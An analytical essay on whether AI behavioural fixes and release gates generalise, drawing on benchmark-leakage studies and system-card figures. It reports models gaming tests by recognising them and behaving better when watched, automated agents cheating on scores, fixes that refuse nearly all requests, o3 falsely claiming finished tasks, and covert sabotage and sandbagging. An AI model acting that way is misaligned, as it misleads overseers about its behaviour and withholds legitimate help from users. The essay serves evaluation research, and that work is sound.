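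In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle had scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average difference was within about two points and was positive about as often as negative. The other five had larger gaps, but they also had obvious flaws. One wasn't split randomly, one had test data from only seven people, and three had a public or private part with at most roughly 100 to 200 examples.

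They also checked the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, one of which drew more than 35,000 entries. Public and private scores differed noticeably, by about a point, in two of the four, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

There were faint signs of overfitting. Gaps too large to be chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected if tuning caused them. Roelofs and colleagues caution that their calculation treats submissions as independent, although many participants use the same software. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

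A determined participant can still overfit to a public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

A fall in rank is weak evidence by itself, though, because chance can easily reorder entries with nearly equal scores. The public leaderboard also lists each participant by their best public score, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, so the top score probably reflects luck as well as skill. Chance has a larger effect when the private set is small. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search-engine benchmark, the system that led on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, when the researchers rescored it on 45 private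 ones. The ranking argument worked for ImageNet because the models' accuracy ranged from 21% to 83% and the new test was large.

### A new school arithmetic test

The results for language models were less reassuring. OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and its questions have since been available on the internet, where developers gather training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a replacement called GSM1k, which cost the researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, about $180,000.

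Human writers looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and, without using language models, wrote new ones with a specified number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8k, leaving 1,205.

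Several tests suggested that the new problems were comparable to the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. The team also tested models that predate GSM8k, but GPT-2's results are weak evidence because it solved under 1% of either set.

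Zhang and colleagues ran 63 models on both tests, using two different prompts. Some of the results, in percent and percentage points, were:

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
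| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Here the order did change, with Math-Shepherd going from 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the old test to 7 points behind on the new one. A harder test would have lowered both scores.

The evidence is stronger for the models as a group than for most individual models. With the main prompt, 17 of the 63 models dropped by more than 1.96 standard errors, when chance alone would produce one or two such drops. With the second prompt, 12 models dropped by that much, but only five did so with both prompts. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on model families, and found that nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems.

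Memorization explains part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to solve GSM8k problems even if the model never saw them. They also mention that developers can overfit less directly, by collecting training data that resembles the test or by picking the version of a model that scores best on it.

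The leading models of the time mostly showed no drop in score on the fresh test. Zhang and colleagues think that a sufficiently capable model learns to do arithmetic in general, even if it has also seen the answers to the original test. The developers of these models may also have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

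### Signs of leakage in 2026

Many newer studies alter existing tasks, which takes less work than writing a new test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rerun of one such study, in which researchers had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k. But both models' scores fell by a similar amount and their ranking stayed the same, as would happen if the changes had simply made the tasks harder. The comparison also lacks a model known to be unfamiliar with the original tasks.

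The same researchers found more direct evidence against Kimi-K3.1-Pro in its output. One task, from a different benchmark, requires a four-part chorale but gives no limits on the vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model stated all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. An automatic judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi-K3.

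*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested four base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, would answer a test question and then write out other questions from the same test with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, in this way. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it went from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. The two least affected models lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points, so high scores did not depend on leaked questions.

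### Applying these methods to a behavioral gate

A developer who writes a fresh version of a gate can use the ranking argument by running other models on both tests, along with the old and updated ones. Suppose five models that nobody tuned on the gate each fail 2 to 4 percentage points more often on the fresh prompts, while the updated model fails 10 points more often. The five models' results show how much harder the new prompts are and how much that varies from model to model, which a single old model can't show. These models need to fail often enough for a difference to be visible, whereas the problem with GPT-2 at arithmetic was that it succeeded too rarely.

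If the developer saved the rejected versions of the update, it can also score the whole series on the fresh prompts, much as Roelofs and colleagues compared first submissions with later ones. Overfitting would appear as gate scores that keep rising from version to version while fresh scores level off.

The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found could easily recur. A developer might ask three people to rate how strongly each candidate prompt invites flattery, then choose new prompts whose ratings match those of the gate prompts. If the candidates are milder on average than the gate prompts, the chosen ones will be milder than their ratings suggest. The fresh test will then be too easy and will hide overfitting. The developer could detect the problem by having new people rate both sets afterwards.

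The reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet are a poor guide to how much a model will overfit to a release gate. Kaggle participants saw only a total score, not the correct answers, and the public parts of the four largest competitions had between about 3,000 and several hundred thousand examples. A gate may have 500 prompts, and the people who fix a model's failures often read those prompts and write training examples to match. Math-Shepherd, whose training rewarded good solutions to this kind of problem, is a closer parallel. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a version of GPT-2 trained on benchmark test sets achieved strong leaderboard scores but could not meaningfully generalize.

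It is also unclear whether greater capability protects against overfitting to a behavioral gate, as it seems to have done for arithmetic. Understanding arithmetic is enough to get new sums right, but a model that understands flattery may still flatter unless training also changes what it tends to do.

Grading also differs, because an arithmetic answer is right or wrong, whereas two careful people can disagree about whether a reply is sycophantic. Even with arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues' automatic grader marked correct answers wrong if they were in an unexpected format. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8k with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, and formatting is a likely reason. It scored 3.1 points higher on the new test than on GSM8k with the first prompt, and 6.4 points lower with the second.

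## New tests run after a behavior has been fixed

The closest behavioral counterpart to a rebuilt arithmetic test is a study in which researchers train a behavior away and then test for it in new situations. They usually make these situations unlike the training cases on purpose, to find out whether the model has learned something general. A gap between results on the training cases and results in the new situations can therefore come from overfitting, distribution shift or both.

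### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported an experiment to reduce covert actions in two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Covert actions include lying, sabotaging a task and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained the models against only one type of covert behavior, then ran 26 evaluations covering a much wider range. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

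Memorizing training cases could hardly explain a drop that large across such varied tests. But tests of this kind are alike in that they tend to put the model under some pressure to act covertly. A model could learn to behave well in those situations and still deceive people in pursuit of a goal it already had. To explore this, the team first trained a version of o4-mini to covertly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the training against covert actions. The sabotage mostly stopped, but further probing still found cases where the model pursued its goal. This was a fairly easy test of the training, since the team had not designed the model to resist safety training.

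The training data also had a coverage gap. It included examples that rewarded models for raising a problem before they broke any rule, but none that rewarded them for admitting a violation afterwards. The team left those out because earlier research had found that showing a model examples of misbehavior can encourage more of it.

After training, the share of responses whose written reasoning showed awareness of being tested also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The team thinks this greater awareness probably explains part of the improvement.

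If every additional response that mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, then test recognition would account for roughly 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-point improvement and 4.6 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point improvement. The true contribution could be smaller, because many of those responses would have been acceptable anyway, or larger, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

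### Fixes found by automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix models, which produced many attempted fixes to compare. They studied ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly retrained a small open model, with about 30 minutes on one processor per attempt. The agents saw each attempt's scores on three to five public tests, but they did not see the test questions or know that a held-out test existed.

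The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that a fix achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A fix's score on each test is the share of the distance to a perfect score that it closes. Raising acceptable behavior from 60% to 80% closes half of that distance, and making behavior worse gives a negative share. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. The mean drops to zero if behavior on any one test does not improve, so an agent could not score well by doing well on one test and ignoring the others.

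The held-out test had to check for the same weakness with different material. For sycophancy, it used a new dataset in which the user keeps pushing back over several turns. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, it used a new setting in which the model uses tools. For power seeking, it was a weaker check because the new games came from a collection the agents had already worked on.

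For all ten failures, the fix that scored highest on the visible tests also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. This is good evidence that the fixes changed something general, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because a fix can lose most of its advantage on a held-out test and still beat the untrained model.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out test to choose among the leading fixes, so it was no longer a fresh sample for the fixes they chose. Their final check used Petri, an automated auditing tool, in which a Claude model invented a scenario, talked to the model under test for up to five turns, and graded its worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen fixes did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

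The results were different when the agents had only one visible test. A team that worked on a single prompt injection test closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, the same fix widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Each percentage is measured from the untrained model's score on the same test, so a difference in difficulty alone cannot explain the result.

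Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different test, and together trained and scored 453 fixes. On the three tests, the median agent's best fix closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the distance. When Chen and colleagues ran each team's winning fix on three tests the team had not worked on, the average change was within three percentage points of zero.

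These are the clearest published figures for a behavioral fix that worked on its target test but on almost no others. They don't show how much of the difference is due to overfitting, because the other tests used different attacks as well as different prompts. Whatever the cause, the fix will do little for users who meet a different attack.

Chen and colleagues' agents produced a fix suited to one test even though the questions were hidden from them. It was enough that the agents knew the test's name, could read the research literature about it and saw a score after every attempt. This contradicts the paper's claim that an agent "never sees benchmark test examples, so it cannot overfit a benchmark".

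Adding more varied tests helped, but a higher score still didn't always mean a better model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took fixes from different points on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits on each. The average audit scores, where lower is safer, were:

| Fix | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
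| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in the audits came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. The top-ranked fix for deception was no safer in the audits than a mid-ranked one, despite scoring higher on the visible tests. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues point out that such small models may already have been close to the safest behavior they could learn. With only four fixes per failure, they also cannot rule out slow gains from the middle to the top. The results are easier to interpret at the bottom, where a fix for deception slightly improved the visible scores but left the model significantly worse in the audits than no training at all.

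In a separate run on sycophancy, the agents could try only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. Their best fix scored higher on the visible tests than the best fix from the ordinary run, but it did worse under Petri, where it was only just better than the untrained model. When the same restriction was applied to a run on power seeking, the resulting fix matched the ordinary one on the visible tests and was far safer in the audits. A gate based on the visible scores would have favored the worse fix for sycophancy and shown no difference between the two for power seeking.

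Chance also inflated the winning scores, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it had written training data that imitated the format of a test.

### Fixes that make a model refuse more

A model can also do well on tests of harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected fixes that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one test, HarmBench, the rejected fixes closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. The most extreme rejected model helped with only 6% of harmless requests, while acceptance required at least 58%.

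New harmful requests would not expose this problem, because a model that refuses everything also handles those well, so the second test has to include requests that the model should help with. In a longer run on a much larger model (32 billion parameters), Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring attempt for the same reason, even though it got more than twice the score of the best accepted one.

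Other side effects were harder to catch. On a test of following instructions, all ten fixed models scored lower than before, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The capability check missed these drops because, with only 200 prompts, it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, published on Anthropic's website, said in its results section that the reported fixes preserve general capability, while the later version says that they "largely" do.

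In the part of the study closest to a commercial release, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best training data brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Petri was a fresh test for the small models, but in this case the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the 65% is comparable to a gate score.

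It is also unclear how long such fixes last. Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a developer runs a gate partway through training, later training could undo a fix after the model has passed.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) raises similar questions about another automated fix. It reports that an agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, as measured by evaluations targeted at those failures. The single-test experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much it can matter whether a differently built test gives the same result.

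### Outside tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Independent researchers can check a developer's claim by testing the released product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in October 2025, two months after OpenAI launched GPT-5 and claimed it was much less sycophantic. Their study shows whether the newer model treated users better in conversations that OpenAI had not set up. It doesn't isolate the effect of a single fix, because the two models differ in many other ways.

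The researchers started with 14 opening messages, including five about conspiracies and five from users showing signs of mania or psychosis. Kimi K2, another AI model, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. It had 56 conversations of 20 turns each with the OpenAI models, using both the ordinary ChatGPT interface and the developer interface for each model. In the ChatGPT interface, research assistants copied every message between the models by hand.

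Two research assistants graded each reply for four kinds of bad behavior and four kinds of good behavior. They rated every instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table gives the average total per reply, which can exceed 3 because a reply can contain several instances.

| Behavior | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-5, developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
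| All bad behavior | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the drama | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 did much better overall. Sycophancy improved least among the bad behaviors, falling by 53% in ChatGPT. OpenAI's claim of a two-thirds fall is consistent with this result, because with only 14 conversations per model, the standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 70%.

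The evidence on harmful advice is weaker. In ChatGPT, the difference between the models is about 1.6 standard errors, and the two human graders' ratings of harmful advice had a correlation of 0.09. The graders agreed more on whether the model reinforced delusions (0.37) and most on whether it suggested outside help (0.68). Kirgis and colleagues also graded everything with GPT-5, and their main results held whichever grader they used.

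Bad behavior fell by 85% when tested through the developer interface but by about 70% in ChatGPT, mostly because GPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface. OpenAI says the developer versions are for evaluating the chat models, but a tester who relied on them would have overstated the improvement in ChatGPT.

Conversation length mattered too. In ChatGPT, the two models reinforced delusions and escalated about equally in the first few turns, and diverged sharply only in the second half. A gate made of single questions might have shown little difference between them, and a fix that passes such a gate could fail later in a conversation, when a vulnerable user may need it most. Twenty turns is still short compared with many of the real conversations that have worried people.

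The improvement may also have been uneven. In open-ended intellectual discussions, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o than it did in conversations about conspiracies or mania. The study includes very few of these intellectual discussions, so a larger test is needed to confirm the difference.

The opening messages came from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench, so Kirgis and colleagues could compare their October results with the benchmark's August results on the same 14 messages. GPT-5 was the grader both times. In August, GPT-5 itself had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good through the developer interface. By October the ratio had reversed. The human graders also scored good behavior higher in October, but by a smaller margin, 5.05 to 1.95.

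GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in the testing procedure is a less likely explanation. OpenAI says the developer version of GPT-5 points to whatever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI can replace that snapshot without changing the name. An outside comparison of "GPT-4o and GPT-5" therefore describes the models only as they were on the day of the test. If OpenAI improved GPT-5 between August and October, some of the gain that Kirgis and colleagues measured came after launch and cannot confirm a claim OpenAI made at launch.

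### Why new wording is not enough

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will also do well on any of these follow-up tests that it recognizes, even if the prompts are new.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognizable tests are to GPT-5.2. They collected the model's responses to several established tests and to real ChatGPT users, then used three measures. First, they showed each full conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. Second, a monitor checked whether the model's reasoning during the conversation explicitly said that this was a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the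 response. The results, in percent, were:

| Source of conversations | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0.000 | 29.06 |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51 | 0.000 | 16.91 |
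| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0.000 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89 | 0.000 | 0.84 |

The samples ranged from 360 conversations for OpenAI-Proof QA to about 300,000 for real traffic. The model's mistakes on real traffic seem to have occurred largely when users were informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 recognized two private tests, OpenAI-Proof QA and MonorepoBench, about as reliably as it recognized the public ones, so it did not need to have seen a test's questions before. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A developer who rewrites every prompt but keeps the format leaves those clues in place.

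If an update makes a model behave well only on exam-like prompts, failure rates will fall equally on the gate and on a fresh test in the same format, but users, whose messages rarely look like exams, will see no improvement. Comparing the two tests will miss this problem, just as it misses overfitting to a shared grader.

The tests for scheming in the table come from the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in more than a quarter of its responses to them, compared with 4.5% for the trained o3, though the two studies may have measured this somewhat differently. Even so, researchers who repeated the experiment on a newer model would find it harder to tell how much of any improvement came from the model recognizing the test. The problem does not depend on safety training. When Apollo Research and OpenAI followed an experimental model through training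 aimed only at capabilities, the share of its responses that showed awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model can recognize a test without acting differently, and the table gives some support to this reply. When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every mathematics problem as a test, but its reasoning while solving them almost never mentioned how the answer would be graded. The first column measures whether a model can identify a test when asked. It doesn't show that the model does so unprompted, and on a mathematics problem the answer would be the same either way.

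The reply is less convincing for tests of behavior, where a model that suspects it is being tested has an obvious way to look better. Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about tests or oversight was far more common in alignment tests than in ordinary conversations and, according to an automated monitor, more likely to affect what the model did.

Apollo Research and OpenAI got more direct evidence by editing a model's reasoning. They removed passages in which the model recognized that it was being tested, or inserted sentences such as "This might be an alignment test", and then let it continue. Both changes affected how often the model acted covertly, so recognizing a test can influence the behavior that their 26 evaluations measured. The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in normal use, because an inserted sentence may affect the model more than a passing suspicion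 of its own.

Developers can try to keep a fix from making a model more likely to recognize an audit. Chen and colleagues, in their runs on larger models, rejected any fix that made a model show more awareness of the audit, on a scale from 1 (no sign) to 10 (volunteering that it is in a test and explaining how it knows). The untrained models scored 1.000 and 1.002, so even a small increase in comments about being tested would have stood out. But this check would have missed a model that learned to recognize audits without saying so.

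A developer can also remove the clues by having the model continue real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations, and the separate copy labeled 5.12% of the results as tests, slightly less than for real traffic. Explicit mentions of an alignment test (0.007%) and metagaming (0.076%) were also rarer than in real traffic.

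## Offline scores compared with measurements on live traffic

A developer can avoid artificial prompts by grading the replies a model gives to real users. Since August 2025, OpenAI has several times published both offline and live figures for the same behavior in the same two models. The live improvement was sometimes smaller than the offline one and sometimes larger, and in a few cases one measurement improved while the other got worse.

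### How live measurement works

The developer draws a random sample of responses from the product's traffic, has a grader label each one, and divides the number of failures by the sample size. The sample has to be random because conversations that users complain about or a filter flags contain far more failures than ordinary ones.

The fairest way to compare two models is an A/B test that assigns users at random, so that the two groups' requests differ only by chance. If the developer instead compares last month's traffic on the old model with this month's on the new one, a school holiday or a wave of new users could change the failure rate. Assigning users rather than single messages also keeps each conversation with one model. The test then includes users' reactions to that model's earlier replies, which an offline test with fixed messages leaves out.

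OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update compared how much people liked the two versions. In a live measurement of failures, a grader instead judges what the models wrote.

The measured improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

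The developer can correct a live rate for the grader's mistakes. Let r be the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Then:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction matters most for live rates, where false alarms can hide much of an improvement, and less on a difficult offline test, where real failures greatly outnumber false alarms.

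### Sycophancy in GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety document released with the model, gives the figures behind the company's claim about sycophancy. They compare gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, with the most recent version of GPT-4o rather than the withdrawn April update.

The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. OpenAI also graded a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common for free users and 75% for paid users. Only these live figures exceed two-thirds, so they are probably the basis for OpenAI's public claim.

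Sycophancy fell by a factor of 2.8 in the offline test and, in live traffic, by a factor of 3.2 for free users and 4 for paid users. If OpenAI had mostly taught the model to do well on the offline test's messages, the live improvement should have been much smaller than the offline one.

The live figures were preliminary, and OpenAI gave no sample sizes or margins of error. If it had graded equal numbers of each model's responses to free users and found 200 sycophantic ones from GPT-4o and 62 from gpt-5-main, the 95% interval for the 69% fall would run from about 59% to 77%, which includes both the offline figure and the figure for paid users. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the offline score is the share of responses that were sycophantic or an average of how sycophantic they were, and these could fall by different amounts.

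The figures also do not rule out some overfitting to the offline messages, because live traffic is not a new sample of the same kind of message. OpenAI chose offline messages that could provoke sycophancy, and the model may have improved more on ordinary requests than on provocative ones. If so, sycophancy might have fallen by only 50% on a new set of equally provocative messages, and the live figures would not have revealed the difference.

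The larger uncertainty is whether the grader that scored responses for sycophancy during training, where the score served as a reward, also produced the offline and live figures. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader or a similar one. If it did, overfitting to the grader would have improved all the figures. However, the human graders in the small study by Kirgis and colleagues also found about half as much sycophancy in GPT-5 as in GPT-4o, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely an artifact of the grader. OpenAI's figures could still overstate it.

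### Deception in GPT-5

The same system card has a less favorable comparison for deception, which OpenAI defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. When training o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI set tasks that the model couldn't complete and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove. Others required a browsing tool that didn't work, or lacked something essential, such as an image the user was asking about.

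OpenAI then tested both models in similar situations. It also ran a monitor, an automatic grader that reads a model's written reasoning, on a large set of conversations representative of production traffic.

| Test | o3, deceptive responses | gpt-5-thinking, deceptive responses | Reduction | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% | 9.7 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% | 5.5 |
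| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% | 2.8 |
| Representative production conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% | 2.3 |

The improvement in production was smaller than on any of the constructed tests, and far smaller than on two of them. Overfitting could explain this, but so could differences between the tests and the production conversations.

One difference is the mix of situations. A constructed test presents the same kind of impossible task every time, whereas production traffic gives a model many other opportunities to deceive. Suppose impossible tasks accounted for 2 percentage points of o3's 4.8% deception rate, and everything else for 2.8. If deception fell by 85% in the first group and 35% in the second, the total would fall to about 2.1%, the rate OpenAI measured, even though the training had worked as well for users with impossible tasks as it did on the tests. OpenAI did find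 that results varied by type of deception. Cases where the model decided not to cite sources, despite a system prompt instruction to do so, became more common, although in many of them there was nothing relevant to cite.

The monitor's mistakes could account for another part of the gap. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of deceptive responses. If those figures hold for o3's production traffic, o3's true rate of deception would be 4.6%, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 1% of honest responses. With the same error rates, gpt-5-thinking's true rate would be 1.4%, a fall of 70% instead of 56%. That is larger than the improvement on the coding test but still much smaller than the improvements on the other two.

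A monitor that relies on written reasoning could also detect less deception simply because the reasoning had become less revealing. OpenAI added results to the card in April 2026 that make this explanation less likely. On average across OpenAI's test environments, monitors could infer more about behavior from gpt-5-thinking's reasoning than from o3's.

Models also identify constructed tests as tests much more often than they identify real traffic as tests, as Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. Some of the improvement on the constructed tests might therefore depend on the model recognizing that it is being tested. The production figures also describe a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI does not say that it assigned users to the two models at random.

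The results of one more OpenAI test fit the overfitting explanation better. AbstentionBench, designed by other researchers, checks whether a model declines to answer questions that are unanswerable or badly posed. It resembles the training situations less closely than the other tests do. o3 declined 44% of the questions it should have declined and gpt-5-thinking declined 53%, which is only 16% fewer failures. This pattern would appear if the model had mainly learned to handle disabled tools and missing images, rather than to recognize its limits in general. But a model can answer an unanswerable question in good faith, so this result is weaker evidence about deception than the others are.

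### Factual errors in GPT-5

OpenAI measured factual errors offline by having the models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and using a grader with web access to check the answers. gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer errors per claim than o3, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%.

In other offline tests, the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking varied widely. On public prompts that ask for long, detailed answers, gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer errors than o3. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions that the models answered without searching the web, the error rate fell only from 46% to 40%, a 13% reduction. The reduction on realistic prompts lies between these two. The developer's choice of test can therefore determine whether offline testing appears to exaggerate or understate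 the benefit to users.

The grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. If so, the human checks are a poor standard for judging the grader, but OpenAI's conclusion rests on its own inspection.

### The October 2025 update on sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common in live use. OpenAI also compared the update with the August 15 version offline, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. In addition, it asked clinicians to compare the update with GPT-4o.

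| Area | Offline failure rate, August to October | Offline reduction | Live reduction | Reduction from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

For severe symptoms, failures fell by a factor of nine offline and about three in live traffic. For emotional reliance, they fell by a factor of about 17 offline and about five in live traffic. For self-harm, the offline and live reductions were nearly the same.

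OpenAI's choice of offline conversations may explain much of the difference in the first and third rows. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI built these tests around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August model launched, so OpenAI ran that model on them afterwards. The rerun removes failures due to chance, but a test built from older models' weaknesses can still exaggerate a new model's improvement.

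Overfitting could also contribute. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in each area, and used them to teach the model and to track its performance before and after deployment. If a guide left out something that matters to a person in crisis, the model could neglect it and still score well in both offline and live measurements.

The live figures are hard to attribute to the model alone. OpenAI says the 65% fall for self-harm came as it rolled out additional safeguards along with the improved model. It had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI doesn't describe random assignment for any of the three live comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cautions that its estimates for the model alone should be higher than the real rates because of such safeguards. The live fall for self-harm may therefore overstate how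 much the model itself improved.

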